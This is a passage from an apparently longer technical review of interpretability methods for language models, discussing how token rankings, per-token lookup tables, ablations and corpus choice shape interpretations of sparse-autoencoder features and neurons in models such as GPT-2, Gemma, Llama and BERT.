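The denominator also affects their claim that single-token features get rarer as models grow, from 1.48% in GPT2-Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. They give 0.50% for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B alone. If the 0.47% were a total over all layers divided by the width of one layer, it would be at least 0.50%, so it probably has a different denominator from the GPT2-Small figure. If both used the same denominator, GPT2-Small might well have the smaller share.

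Of the 364 features, 331 are in layer 0, where they make up 1.35% of all features. Cho and colleagues attribute this to layer 0 encoding the token's identity before attention moves information between positions. If that is right, every feature in layer 0 can depend only on the token and its position in the text, including the nearly 99% that fail the criteria. Presumably many of those respond to any token in a group, not just to one particular token.

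### What happens when one removes the feature

In the second half of the study, Cho and colleagues measured the effects of single-token features by ablating them one at a time. They compared the logit of each feature's token with its value in the unmodified run, and averaged the difference over all positions where the feature was active in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens each.

When the feature is active on *weather*, the model is predicting the token after *weather*. A drop in the logit for *weather* therefore means that the model has become less likely to repeat the word.

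After a correction for the number of tests, the drop was significantly larger than for control features in 178 of 208 layer conditions, each of which is one layer of one model with one type of SAE. All 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B passed, as did 31 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The result was weakest for the smaller Gemma-3-1B, where only 9 of 26 layers passed with one of its two sets of SAEs.

Most of these effects are tiny. In six of the seven combinations of model and SAE, the median change was between −0.002 and −0.027. With the other logits held fixed, a change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about a quarter of a percent. The median was large only in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%. The effects grow with depth. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's SAEs, the mean drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. Removing an early feature disturbed the layers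 after it more.

The controls make the result somewhat less impressive. They were random features with a similar typical activation strength and, according to an appendix, were measured at the same positions. But an SAE feature is off at most positions, and removing a feature that is off changes nothing, which may partly explain why the controls' median effect was practically zero everywhere.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a stricter comparison. They selected features whose weights point to a group of closely related tokens, and paired each with a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and matched in size. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the selected feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the control did. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the selected features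 and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. These numbers are much larger partly because Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activated it most, so they are weak evidence of its average effect.

### The same word under different SAEs

Cho and colleagues also looked at how much of the token's identity remains in the internal state right after they remove the feature. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to an intermediate state, as though the remaining layers did not exist. A feature counts as recovered if its token's rank stays within twice the original rank. (Ranks up to 5 always count.)

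Recovery was 71% in Gemma-2-2B and 62% in Gemma-2-9B with GemmaScope, Google's collection of SAEs. It was 96% to 98% with LlamaScope, a collection for Llama-type models. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, so other features can replace the missing one. But high recovery was not unique to LlamaScope, since GemmaScope reached 91% on Gemma-3-1B.

"Recovery" is a slightly odd word for this, since no later layer could have repaired anything. The measure is also coarse, because a token that ranks first by a wide margin can lose a lot of its score and still rank first. This might explain why Llama-3.1-8B has both the highest recovery and by far the largest drop in the final logit.

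Comparisons within one model are more convincing because they hold the model and the word fixed. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs each have a feature for *al*, as in "et al." Removing one feature lowers the logit for *al* by 0.38, and removing the other lowers it by 2.72. A researcher who compared only the features' top tokens might well think they had found the same feature twice. Cho and colleagues could not identify the cause of the difference. Changing only the SAE's activation function produced a difference in the opposite direction from the one between the two collections, so other parts of the training recipe remain possible causes.

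### Why the ablations support rankings only indirectly

It would be natural to read these results as showing that if a token tops a feature's list, removing the feature will lower that token's logit. But Cho and colleagues did not choose the features for their ablations by activation. Their activation criteria found almost no features in LlamaScope, so they switched to a method that uses only weights. For each feature, they computed the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They kept a feature if its best match had a cosine above 0.2 and stood out from the second-best match more than in 99% of the features in that layer. (By design, at most about 1% of a layer can pass, so the similar percentages they find across many SAEs are not very informative.)

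This choice makes the result less surprising. Let $u_t$ be the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token $t$ from the final state. Ignoring normalisation and everything the later layers do, removing a feature with activation $f_i(x)$ and direction $d_i$ changes that logit by

$$\Delta z_t \approx -f_i(x)\,(u_t\cdot d_i)$$

GPT-2 and Gemma-2 use the same vectors to embed tokens and to compute logits. If a feature's direction resembles the embedding of *weather*, its product with $u_t$ for *weather* must therefore be positive, and the direct effect of removing the feature must be negative. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate vectors, so selecting features by their resemblance to a token's embedding does not determine either sign.

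Cho and colleagues tested for this problem by instead removing features that were not single-token features but had a direction about equally close to the same embedding. Removing the single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine combinations of model and layer. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the mean change was −0.475 for single-token features and −0.035 for the others.

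The matching was loose, however. Few features had an embedding alignment within 0.02 of the original's, so the researchers usually had to take the nearest ones available. The median difference in cosine was 0.18 for GemmaScope and 0.51 for LlamaScope. Some of the controls also had substantial effects. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean change was −1.91 for the single-token features and −1.32 for the controls, which were much less well aligned. When the researchers restricted the comparison in Gemma-2-2B to controls within 0.02, the difference remained in four of five layers. So alignment probably doesn't account for the whole effect, but it is hard to say how much it accounts for.

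These features overlap with those identified by token rankings. For the single-token features found by activation, the mean cosine between the decoder direction and the top token's embedding was 0.67, and for 89% of them the decoder direction promoted the top token more than any other. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 2,872 features chosen by alignment were active on their token at least once. This is weak evidence that a feature is specific to that token, since it could be active once on *weather* and thousands of times on other tokens. A direct test would remove the features that pass the two-way coverage test.

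### Detectors that suppress their own word

Voita and colleagues did start from activations, and their findings seem to contradict all this. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They compared this vector with the output vectors of all tokens to see which tokens it promotes and suppresses. Over 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. A neuron that detects *school* promotes *girl*, *boy* and *district*, and the tokens it suppresses most are forms of *school*. The *weather* detector promotes *patterns* and *conditions*.

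This makes sense for a model that has to predict the next token. The residual stream at *school* starts out as the embedding of *school*, but the next word is rarely *school* again. At some point the model has to replace information about the current word with a prediction of the next.

The two findings can both be true because a neuron contributes a change to the residual stream, while an SAE describes the stream's whole state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream has a component of 10 in the direction of *school*, and a neuron that detects the word subtracts 2 from it. An SAE trained on the state after that layer would still represent the remaining 8. The neuron and the SAE feature both respond to *school*, but removing the feature would take away the 8 and lower the word's score, while removing the neuron would restore the 2 and raise it.

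The way Cho and colleagues selected features adds to the contrast. They ablated only features that point towards their token's embedding, so a feature that is active on *school* but points away from the embedding of *school* could not have been in their sample.

The models differ as well. OPT uses ordinary ReLU neurons, but most current models use gated ones, whose activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the directions that neurons read with the directions they write in 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, neurons that write along a direction they read mostly reinforce it, and removal becomes common only towards the last layers. In some of the early and middle layers of one Llama model, up to half of the neurons write along a direction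 they read. Because of this reinforcement, Gerstner and Schütze question how general the suppression in OPT's early layers is. But they looked only at weights, and they acknowledge that their method might not classify OPT's token detectors as removing their input. Nobody in these studies ran the same test on both kinds of model, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

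A token list that consists entirely of forms of *school* could come from a component that makes *school* more likely or from one that makes it less likely.

### Describing the output instead

A third possibility is that the component mainly promotes some other word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give an example from Gemma-2 in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. A feature in layer 8 is active on *primary*, and the tokens closest to its decoder direction are also forms of *primary*. When they amplified the feature strongly, the model wrote *school* over and over, as if the previous word had been *primary*. Someone relying on either the token ranking or the feature's own weights would have wrongly expected the model to repeat *primary*.

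To see how common this is, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens its decoder direction promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both, and even these often promoted a word that goes with the detected word. For example, amplifying a feature for *contact* made the model write about *lenses*.

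This matters for steering a model by amplifying features. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, steering scores on an existing benchmark improved two- to threefold over earlier published SAE results. They conclude that the inputs that activate a feature do little to predict whether it will steer well.

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to describe a feature's effect on the output. One lists the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, and the other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then turns each list into a description. To test the descriptions, they amplified the feature while the model generated text, then asked a judge model to pick the text that matched the description from three sets, two of which came from random features. On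 residual-stream features of Gemma-2, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on top-activating text, and 56.5% and 54.9% with the two kinds based on outputs. Guessing would give 33.3%. Input descriptions therefore carry some information about the output, and output descriptions are still far from perfect. Combining input and output descriptions gave the best results.

They also read both descriptions of 100 features whose descriptions had passed the tests. In 41 cases the two were similar. In 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the other. In the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. If these proportions are typical, a token ranking would give a fair idea of the output for fewer than half of such features.

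The tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses can also help to find the inputs that activate it. Some features appear dead because nothing in a corpus activates them, so they have no token ranking. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of those in MLP layers. In almost three quarters of these cases, the prompt that worked was the special starting token followed by one other token. Many of these features could therefore respond to a single token that the corpus lacked, or contained only in contexts where the feature stays inactive.

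A list of promoted tokens is also limited because a feature's effect can vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects than features the model uses to copy or to apply a rule given in the prompt. When a feature helps the model copy a word, the word it promotes depends on which word is being copied.

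## How much the current token predicts and what context adds

Most features and neurons are not single-token detectors, but the current token may still help predict how active they are. To measure how much it helps, a researcher can keep the mean activation for every token in the ranking, not just the top 30, and use each mean as a prediction. For example, the feature's predicted activation on any *wait* is its average on *wait*. These predictions form a lookup table with one number per token and no information about context.

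### Variance explained by token identity

Let $t_p$ be the token at position $p$ and $\mu$ the feature's average activation over the whole corpus. The share of variance explained by token identity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_p \left(f(p) - \bar f(t_p)\right)^2}{\sum_p \left(f(p) - \mu\right)^2}$$

The denominator is the squared error from predicting $\mu$ everywhere, and the numerator is the squared error from using the lookup table. $R^2$ is 1 if each token has the same activation every time it occurs, and 0 if all tokens have the same mean activation.

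In the invented example with *Hmm*, *wait* and *the*, suppose that for each token, the feature has the same strength every time it is on. The denominator is then about 29,600 and the numerator about 5,960, so $R^2$ is about 0.80. Roughly 70% of the remaining error comes from *the*, which has less than a fifth of the activation mass. The table predicts 0.24 for every *the*, but the actual activation is either 0 or 6.

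The remaining 20% comes from the earlier tokens and the position in the text. It isn't noise, because the same text always produces the same activation. But the other 80% doesn't necessarily come from the current token. For the feature that was active throughout a document about beekeeping, the table would predict its activation on *hive* well, even though the word itself makes no difference.

Unlike token concentration and token entropy, $R^2$ depends on the firing rate. If a feature is active only on *the*, at strength 6 on 4% of occurrences, its $R^2$ is about 0.04. For a rarely active feature that is active on only one token, at a constant strength, $R^2$ is almost equal to the firing rate on that token.

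Gurnee and colleagues used a yes-or-no version of this measure to find their word-detecting neurons in GPT-2. For each neuron they tried several hundred labels, such as whether the token contains a digit, and computed

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{no}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of positions with the label, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the neuron's activation, and the other two variances are for positions with and without the label. In the invented example, the label "the token is *wait*" explains 77% of the variance, so the rest of the lookup table adds less than three percentage points.

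"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" examined neurons that recurred across copies of GPT-2. For 18 of the 26 letters, it found neurons that respond most strongly to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens beginning with it. It also repeated its tests with every label shifted by one position, which identified many of the neurons that respond to the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6.

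### Why the test needs new text

A lookup table usually looks better on the text that the researcher used to build it. If a token occurs once, its mean is its only activation, so the table predicts that activation perfectly even if the token has nothing to do with the feature. For a feature whose activations fall on random positions, the expected $R^2$ on the same text is

$$\frac{V-1}{N-1}$$

with $V$ distinct tokens and $N$ positions. With 5,000 distinct tokens in 64,000 positions, that is about 8%. If the same corpus has 45,000 distinct trigrams, a trigram table will seem to explain about 70% of the variance in a feature that trigrams cannot predict at all.

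On new text, the trigram table would do worse than always predicting $\mu$. For a trigram that occurred once, the table's prediction is a single random activation. If the activations have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on a new occurrence is $2\sigma^2$, twice the error from predicting $\mu$. The remedy is to build the table on some documents and compute $R^2$ on others. Many n-grams in the new documents will be missing from the table, and for these the researcher can use the mean of the last token. The researcher can also choose the shrinkage constant $m$ by trying several values and seeing which predicts best on new text.

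Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, ran such a test on every neuron in a small six-layer model. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts with the highest activations, built lookup tables from ten of them and tested the tables on the other ten. One table used only the current token, and the other used the current token and the five before it. The tables stored maximum activations instead of means, and a neuron counted as firing if its activation was above half its highest known value.

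In the results below, precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, and recall is the share of actual firings that the table predicted.

| Layer | Current token: precision | Current token: recall | With five earlier tokens: precision | With five earlier tokens: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

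The tables contain maximum activations, so both would have a recall of 1 on the texts used to build them. On new texts, the longer table missed at least 74% of firings in every layer, because a sequence of six tokens rarely recurs. When a sequence did recur, the neuron usually fired again.

The single-token table caught most firings but also predicted many that did not occur. This is partly because the table uses maximums, so one strong activation on *the* makes it predict a firing on every *the*. A table of means would predict fewer firings and probably have higher precision and lower recall. The test texts contained unusually strong activations, so the numbers may be quite different on ordinary text.

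Foote and colleagues proposed a method that keeps only the context that matters to a neuron's activation. They started from the token with the highest activation and added earlier tokens until the neuron reached at least half its original activation. Then they replaced each remaining token in turn to see which ones the activation depended on, and stored those as a pattern. In layer 0, this raised precision from 0.45 to 0.67 and lowered recall only from 0.89 to 0.84. In layer 5, precision rose from 0.20 to 0.38 and recall fell from 0.81 to 0.68. Context improved precision substantially in both layers, but in layer 5 most predicted firings still did not occur.

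Some neurons respond to patterns that no table of this kind can show. One neuron in the study was active on many unrelated tokens, as long as they belonged to a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text. Its top tokens would mostly depend on which sequences the corpus repeats.

### Lookup tables and GPT-4's explanations

The best-known use of per-token means as a baseline is in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, and it was much like the one Bricken and colleagues used with Claude. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the neuron's actual activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation.

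They compared these explanations with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation per token, and with explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. The table has the advantage of holding a separate number for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, while an explanation is only a few words long but can include context.

Another baseline used only the model's weights. According to the project's documentation, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms, the input weight between token $t$ and neuron $j$ is

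$$\sum_k e_{t,k}\, g_k\, w_{k,j}$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $g$ is the scaling that the model applies before the MLP, and $w_j$ is the vector of the neuron's input weights. This roughly measures how strongly the neuron would respond if the residual stream still contained nothing but the embedding. It requires no corpus, so a rare token's weight is as precise as a common one's. But it ignores everything that attention and earlier MLPs have added, so one would expect it to work best in the early layers.

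Scores in the comparison were generally low and fell with depth. The average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the prediction explains after the best linear rescaling, so a score of 0.147 means the prediction explains about 2% of the variance. The lookup table in the invented example has an $R^2$ of 0.80 on its own text, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.89.

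The token baselines also helped locate neurons that depend on context. Bills and colleagues say the comparison led them to many nontrivial neurons, including some for similes, and they released a list of neuron clusters that GPT-4 could explain well from whole texts but not from tokens. Anyone with a lookup table can look for context-dependent features by sorting features by $R^2$ and starting with the lowest.

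Correlation doesn't account for whether an error affects the model's output, so the researchers also used an ablation score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones, measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, and divided this by the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's overall mean. The score is one minus that ratio, which has the same form as $R^2$ but with changes in the output in place of squared errors. They mostly used correlation because the ablation score took a lot of compute and the two agreed reasonably well. The calculation doesn't require a written explanation, so a researcher could use token means instead of GPT-4's predictions and see how much of the neuron's effect on the output remains.

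Even the highest-scoring explanations were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (about the top 0.6%) whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. Precision, the share of these phrases on which the neuron was active, averaged 0.64. The researchers also searched a corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those fit the explanation. Recall, the share that did, averaged 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on *Wednesday* and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on *Thursday*.

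Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong explanation of a neuron can still score well. Suppose a neuron is active only on *2000*, and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If 1 in 1,000 texts contains *2001*, the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is only about 0.5%, so the score will almost never reflect the mistake. A lookup table would show the mistake, since *2001* would have a mean activation of zero in any corpus where it occurs.

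Their criterion is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, and GPT-2's neurons often have small positive activations on barely relevant tokens. Counting these may lower recall and raise precision. They also found a correlation of −0.1 between OpenAI's score and the combined measure of precision and recall, but all 300 neurons had OpenAI scores above 0.8, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little.

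### SAEs with a lookup table built in

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, made the lookup table part of the SAE, rather than using it to test features after training. They argue that ordinary SAEs devote many features to the current token for two reasons. First, the internal state at a position is often similar to the state the model would produce from the last few tokens alone. In GPT-2 Small, three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation. Second, some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so training rewards an SAE for reconstructing these well.

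To test this, they ran single tokens through GPT-2 Small, preceded only by the special starting token. In layer 8, 76% of the features of a widely used SAE could be activated by a lone token. They also tried to predict which tokens would activate each feature. For 39% of the features that a lone token could activate, the prediction matched the token with the strongest activation, and for 66% it matched at least one activating token.

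The 76% includes every feature that at least one of the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens could activate. Because a single unusual token was enough, some of these features may still depend mostly on context in ordinary text. A different estimate in the same study found that 35% to 45% of features in SAEs of this size mainly reconstruct common single tokens. A minority of features in layer 8 did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

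A tokenized SAE adds one vector $\ell_t$ for each token $t$ to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \ell_t$$

Training starts with $\ell_t$ set to the internal state that the model produces for $t$ without context, partly scaled down, and then adjusts it. If the SAE had no features, the best choice for $b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \ell_t$ would be the average internal state over all occurrences of $t$, which is the per-token mean of the whole state instead of one feature's activation. The features then mainly have to account for how each occurrence differs from that average.

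With the table in place, lone tokens activated fewer than 5% of the features. The unchanged encoder still receives the full internal state, so a feature could still detect a single token, but it would improve the reconstruction much less than it would without the table.

The table also improved the SAEs. In GPT-2 Small, they needed about 25% fewer active features for the same accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much the model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the internal state. The table reduced this rise by 41% in layer 12, 32% in layer 16 and 22% in layer 20. This decline is consistent with the current token mattering less in later layers, although these SAEs were trained only briefly.

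It is less certain that the new features are more meaningful. In a blind comparison, the researchers rated 20 features from each SAE on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). Adding the table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. But the public SAE from the first experiment, which has no table, scored 2.5, so other aspects of training probably matter too.

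The number of features in an SAE also affects what share of them describe tokens. In an online discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, the developers reported that in an ordinary SAE with 64 times as many features as the model has dimensions, about 25% of the features were similar to the vectors in the lookup table. In smaller SAEs, the share was as high as 66%.

### When an earlier word causes the activation

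A component in the model's first layer can distinguish between two occurrences of *the*, which a lookup table cannot do. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) held the current token fixed at *the* and examined how the preceding text affects first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small. One neuron's input rises if that text contains words like *London*, *favour* and *colour*, and falls if it contains words like *Texas*, *favor* and *color*. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English even on a word that both spell the same way. Gibson found it and over a hundred others mostly from the weights, without collecting activations on a large corpus.

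Many features are active at least occasionally on common words such as *the*. In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) call the 122 most frequent tokens "function tokens". These are mostly punctuation and grammatical words, and they make up 40% of ordinary text. Zhang, Lin and Li ran about 5 million tokens through Gemma-2-9B and recorded which of roughly a million SAE features were active at least once on each token. In layer 20, the full stop alone activated 51% of the features, and the ten most frequent tokens together activated 76%. Those ten tokens together activated 49% in layer 9 and 68% in layer 31.

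Frequent tokens would activate many features even if activations occurred at random, because they occur so often. Comparing equal numbers of occurrences of common and rare tokens would be fairer. Still, the counts show that a typical feature in layer 20 is active on at least one full stop, comma or *the*. These tokens will rarely appear in the feature's ranking, because it is off on almost all their other occurrences.

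Their opening example is a text about Harry Potter where the model has to predict *Britain* after the word *in*. At *Harry*, a feature for Harry Potter is active. At *in*, features for J.K. Rowling and for locations become active again, and a feature for French is suppressed. A feature for England also becomes active, which leads the model to predict *Britain*. The word *in* has no particular connection to Rowling or England, so that information must come from earlier words.

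Suppose that *Rowling* occurs 10 times in a corpus and *in* occurs 1,000 times, 10 of them shortly after *Rowling*. The Rowling feature has an activation of 8 on each *Rowling* and on each of those 10 *in*s, and is off everywhere else. Its mean activation is 8 on *Rowling* and 0.08 on *in*, so *Rowling* ranks far above *in* and the ranking suggests the right name for the feature. But half of the feature's total activation is on *in*, and someone who thought the feature only detected the word *Rowling* would miss this.

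The ranking is more misleading for the England feature. Suppose the feature is active on *in* whenever the text concerns an English author, and the corpus consists of short biographies of such authors. *In* will then have a high mean, and *born in* an even higher one. The names that cause the activation may be missing from the list, because the feature doesn't have to be active on them. A longer n-gram helps only if it includes the name.

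Zhang and colleagues recorded the same effect in actual prompts. They asked a version of Gemma-2-9B trained for conversation to name the capital of Russia in Chinese. A feature for speaking Chinese first activated at *Chinese* and a feature for Russia at *Russia*, and both activated again at function tokens such as the colon, *the* and the line break. When the researchers changed *Russia* to *UK*, a feature for the UK activated at the same kinds of token instead. These tokens had stayed the same, so the change must have come from the word the researchers replaced.

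They then amplified features only at the last line break before the answer. When asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answered "Japan". Amplifying the Chinese feature made it give that answer in Chinese, and amplifying the Russia feature made it answer "Russia". An activation on a line break can therefore affect the answer, at least when a researcher amplifies it enough.

### Features for whole passages

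If a feature's meaning depends on a longer stretch of text, it may be better to train the SAE on longer stretches. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the internal states of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In their Mean-Chunk version, the SAE reconstructs this average. In the Cross-Chunk version, it predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The model processed the two chunks separately.

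Averaging internal states over a chunk reduces the influence of individual words. Suppose each state is the sum of a part shared by the whole chunk and a part specific to the current token. If the token-specific parts are independent and average to zero, then averaging over 128 tokens makes them about 11 times smaller ($\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$), while the shared part stays the same size. A word that recurs throughout the chunk does not average out, so Mean-Chunk features can still depend on wording. Predicting the neighbouring chunk discourages this, because the two chunks often share a subject but use different words.

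To test for meaning beyond surface patterns, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random features from each SAE and looked at ten strongly activating contexts per feature, all from different documents. A feature passed if at least six of the contexts shared a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. Of the Mean-Chunk features, 34.8% passed, compared with 17.2% for a standard single-token SAE.

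A feature also fails this test if its contexts have no clear concept in common, so the other 82.8% of token-level features don't necessarily follow only surface rules. Like other tests based on top examples, this one leaves out weaker activations.

Another test measured how well features detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Such passages often contain *wait*, but the word is neither necessary nor sufficient for backtracking. With cue words like *wait* removed, Mean-Chunk features detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. These rates don't account for false alarms.

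The chunk-level features were also better at finding a passage's neighbour from the same document when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in the top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

A chunk-level feature has one activation for the whole chunk, so there is no mean activation per token to rank. One could list the most common words in the chunks where the feature is active, but the list would describe the topic and would not tie the activation to any particular word.

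### Token histograms and co-occurrence graphs

For token-level features, one can also keep the surrounding words without changing the SAE. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) built a graph for each feature from the 30 most common tokens near its strong activations, connecting two tokens if they occurred together at least three times. It covered 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, using about 79,000 tokens of artificial text that included code, web addresses, emails and several languages. It then grouped features with similar graphs into ten clusters, and repeated the clustering with token histograms, which record only how often each token occurs, and again with the features' decoder directions.

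To compare the clusters, the researchers labelled each feature by whether its common tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. Purity is the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster. It was 0.854 for clusters built from histograms, 0.760 for graphs and 0.754 for decoder directions. In clusters where letters were the most common label, the graphs had an average purity of 0.516. Decoder directions produced no such cluster, so their purity there was counted as 0.

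The histograms had a built-in advantage, because the labels come from the same tokens that the histograms count. The graphs only record how often tokens occur together, not which token is which. Decoder directions gave a purity of 0.754, but symbols seem to have been the most common label in all ten clusters. If so, that purity is just the share of features labelled as symbols, and putting every feature into a single cluster would give the same result. The graphs' purity of 0.760 would then be less than one percentage point better than not clustering at all.

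The study therefore gives little reason to prefer graphs for sorting features by type of character. These labels cannot be used to test whether graphs help with features that depend on context. The window around each activation includes earlier words that may have caused it, but also later words, which cannot have affected it.

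## When a different corpus gives a different pattern

The words around a token can cause an activation, so the patterns a researcher finds depend on the texts in the corpus. The best-known demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In BERT, unlike in the models described so far, later words can affect the internal state at earlier positions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual BERT neurons and often found a different pattern in each corpus.

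### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They studied BERT's final-layer state at the special starting token, a vector of 768 numbers that researchers commonly use to represent the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. For each neuron they examined, they sorted the sentences in a corpus by that number and read the top ten.

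For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only the Quora questions could easily have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

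To find out how common this is, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or random sentences. Two annotators labelled each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which of the three kinds it was. A pattern was any property, such as a phrase or a sentence length, shared by at least three of the ten sentences.

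| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

So the patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, but they appeared as often for random directions as for neurons. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron encodes that pattern.

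Across the four corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Some of a neuron's patterns may come from the same corpus, because annotators could record several patterns for one set. The counts for the four corpora add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of sets, so the average may come from fewer than 25 neurons.

### Narrow corpora and the geometry of BERT's space

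One of the two main causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that common corpora are narrow. Quora has few sentences about characters emptying their pockets, and novels have few questions about song lyrics. A linear classifier could usually predict a sentence's corpus from its vector, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's embedding space.

This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why there are patterns at all. The paper attributes them to the geometry of the space. Sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar content, so each corpus forms clusters, such as questions about songs. The sentences farthest in any given direction will often come from the same cluster and share its topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. In another corpus, a different cluster lies farthest out.

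To test whether the patterns come mainly from local clusters, they checked if a direction's top sentences were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant, but both overlaps are tiny, so the result only modestly supports this explanation.

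Some sentences are far from all the others. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing these sentences, or even the most distant 10%, did not eliminate the illusion. Differences between annotators probably contributed too, since one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

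The study ranked sentences, but one of its tests is close to a token ranking. For each neuron, the researchers divided a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. They tested 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four corpora, so fewer than one in ten of the trends found in any one corpus appeared in all the others.

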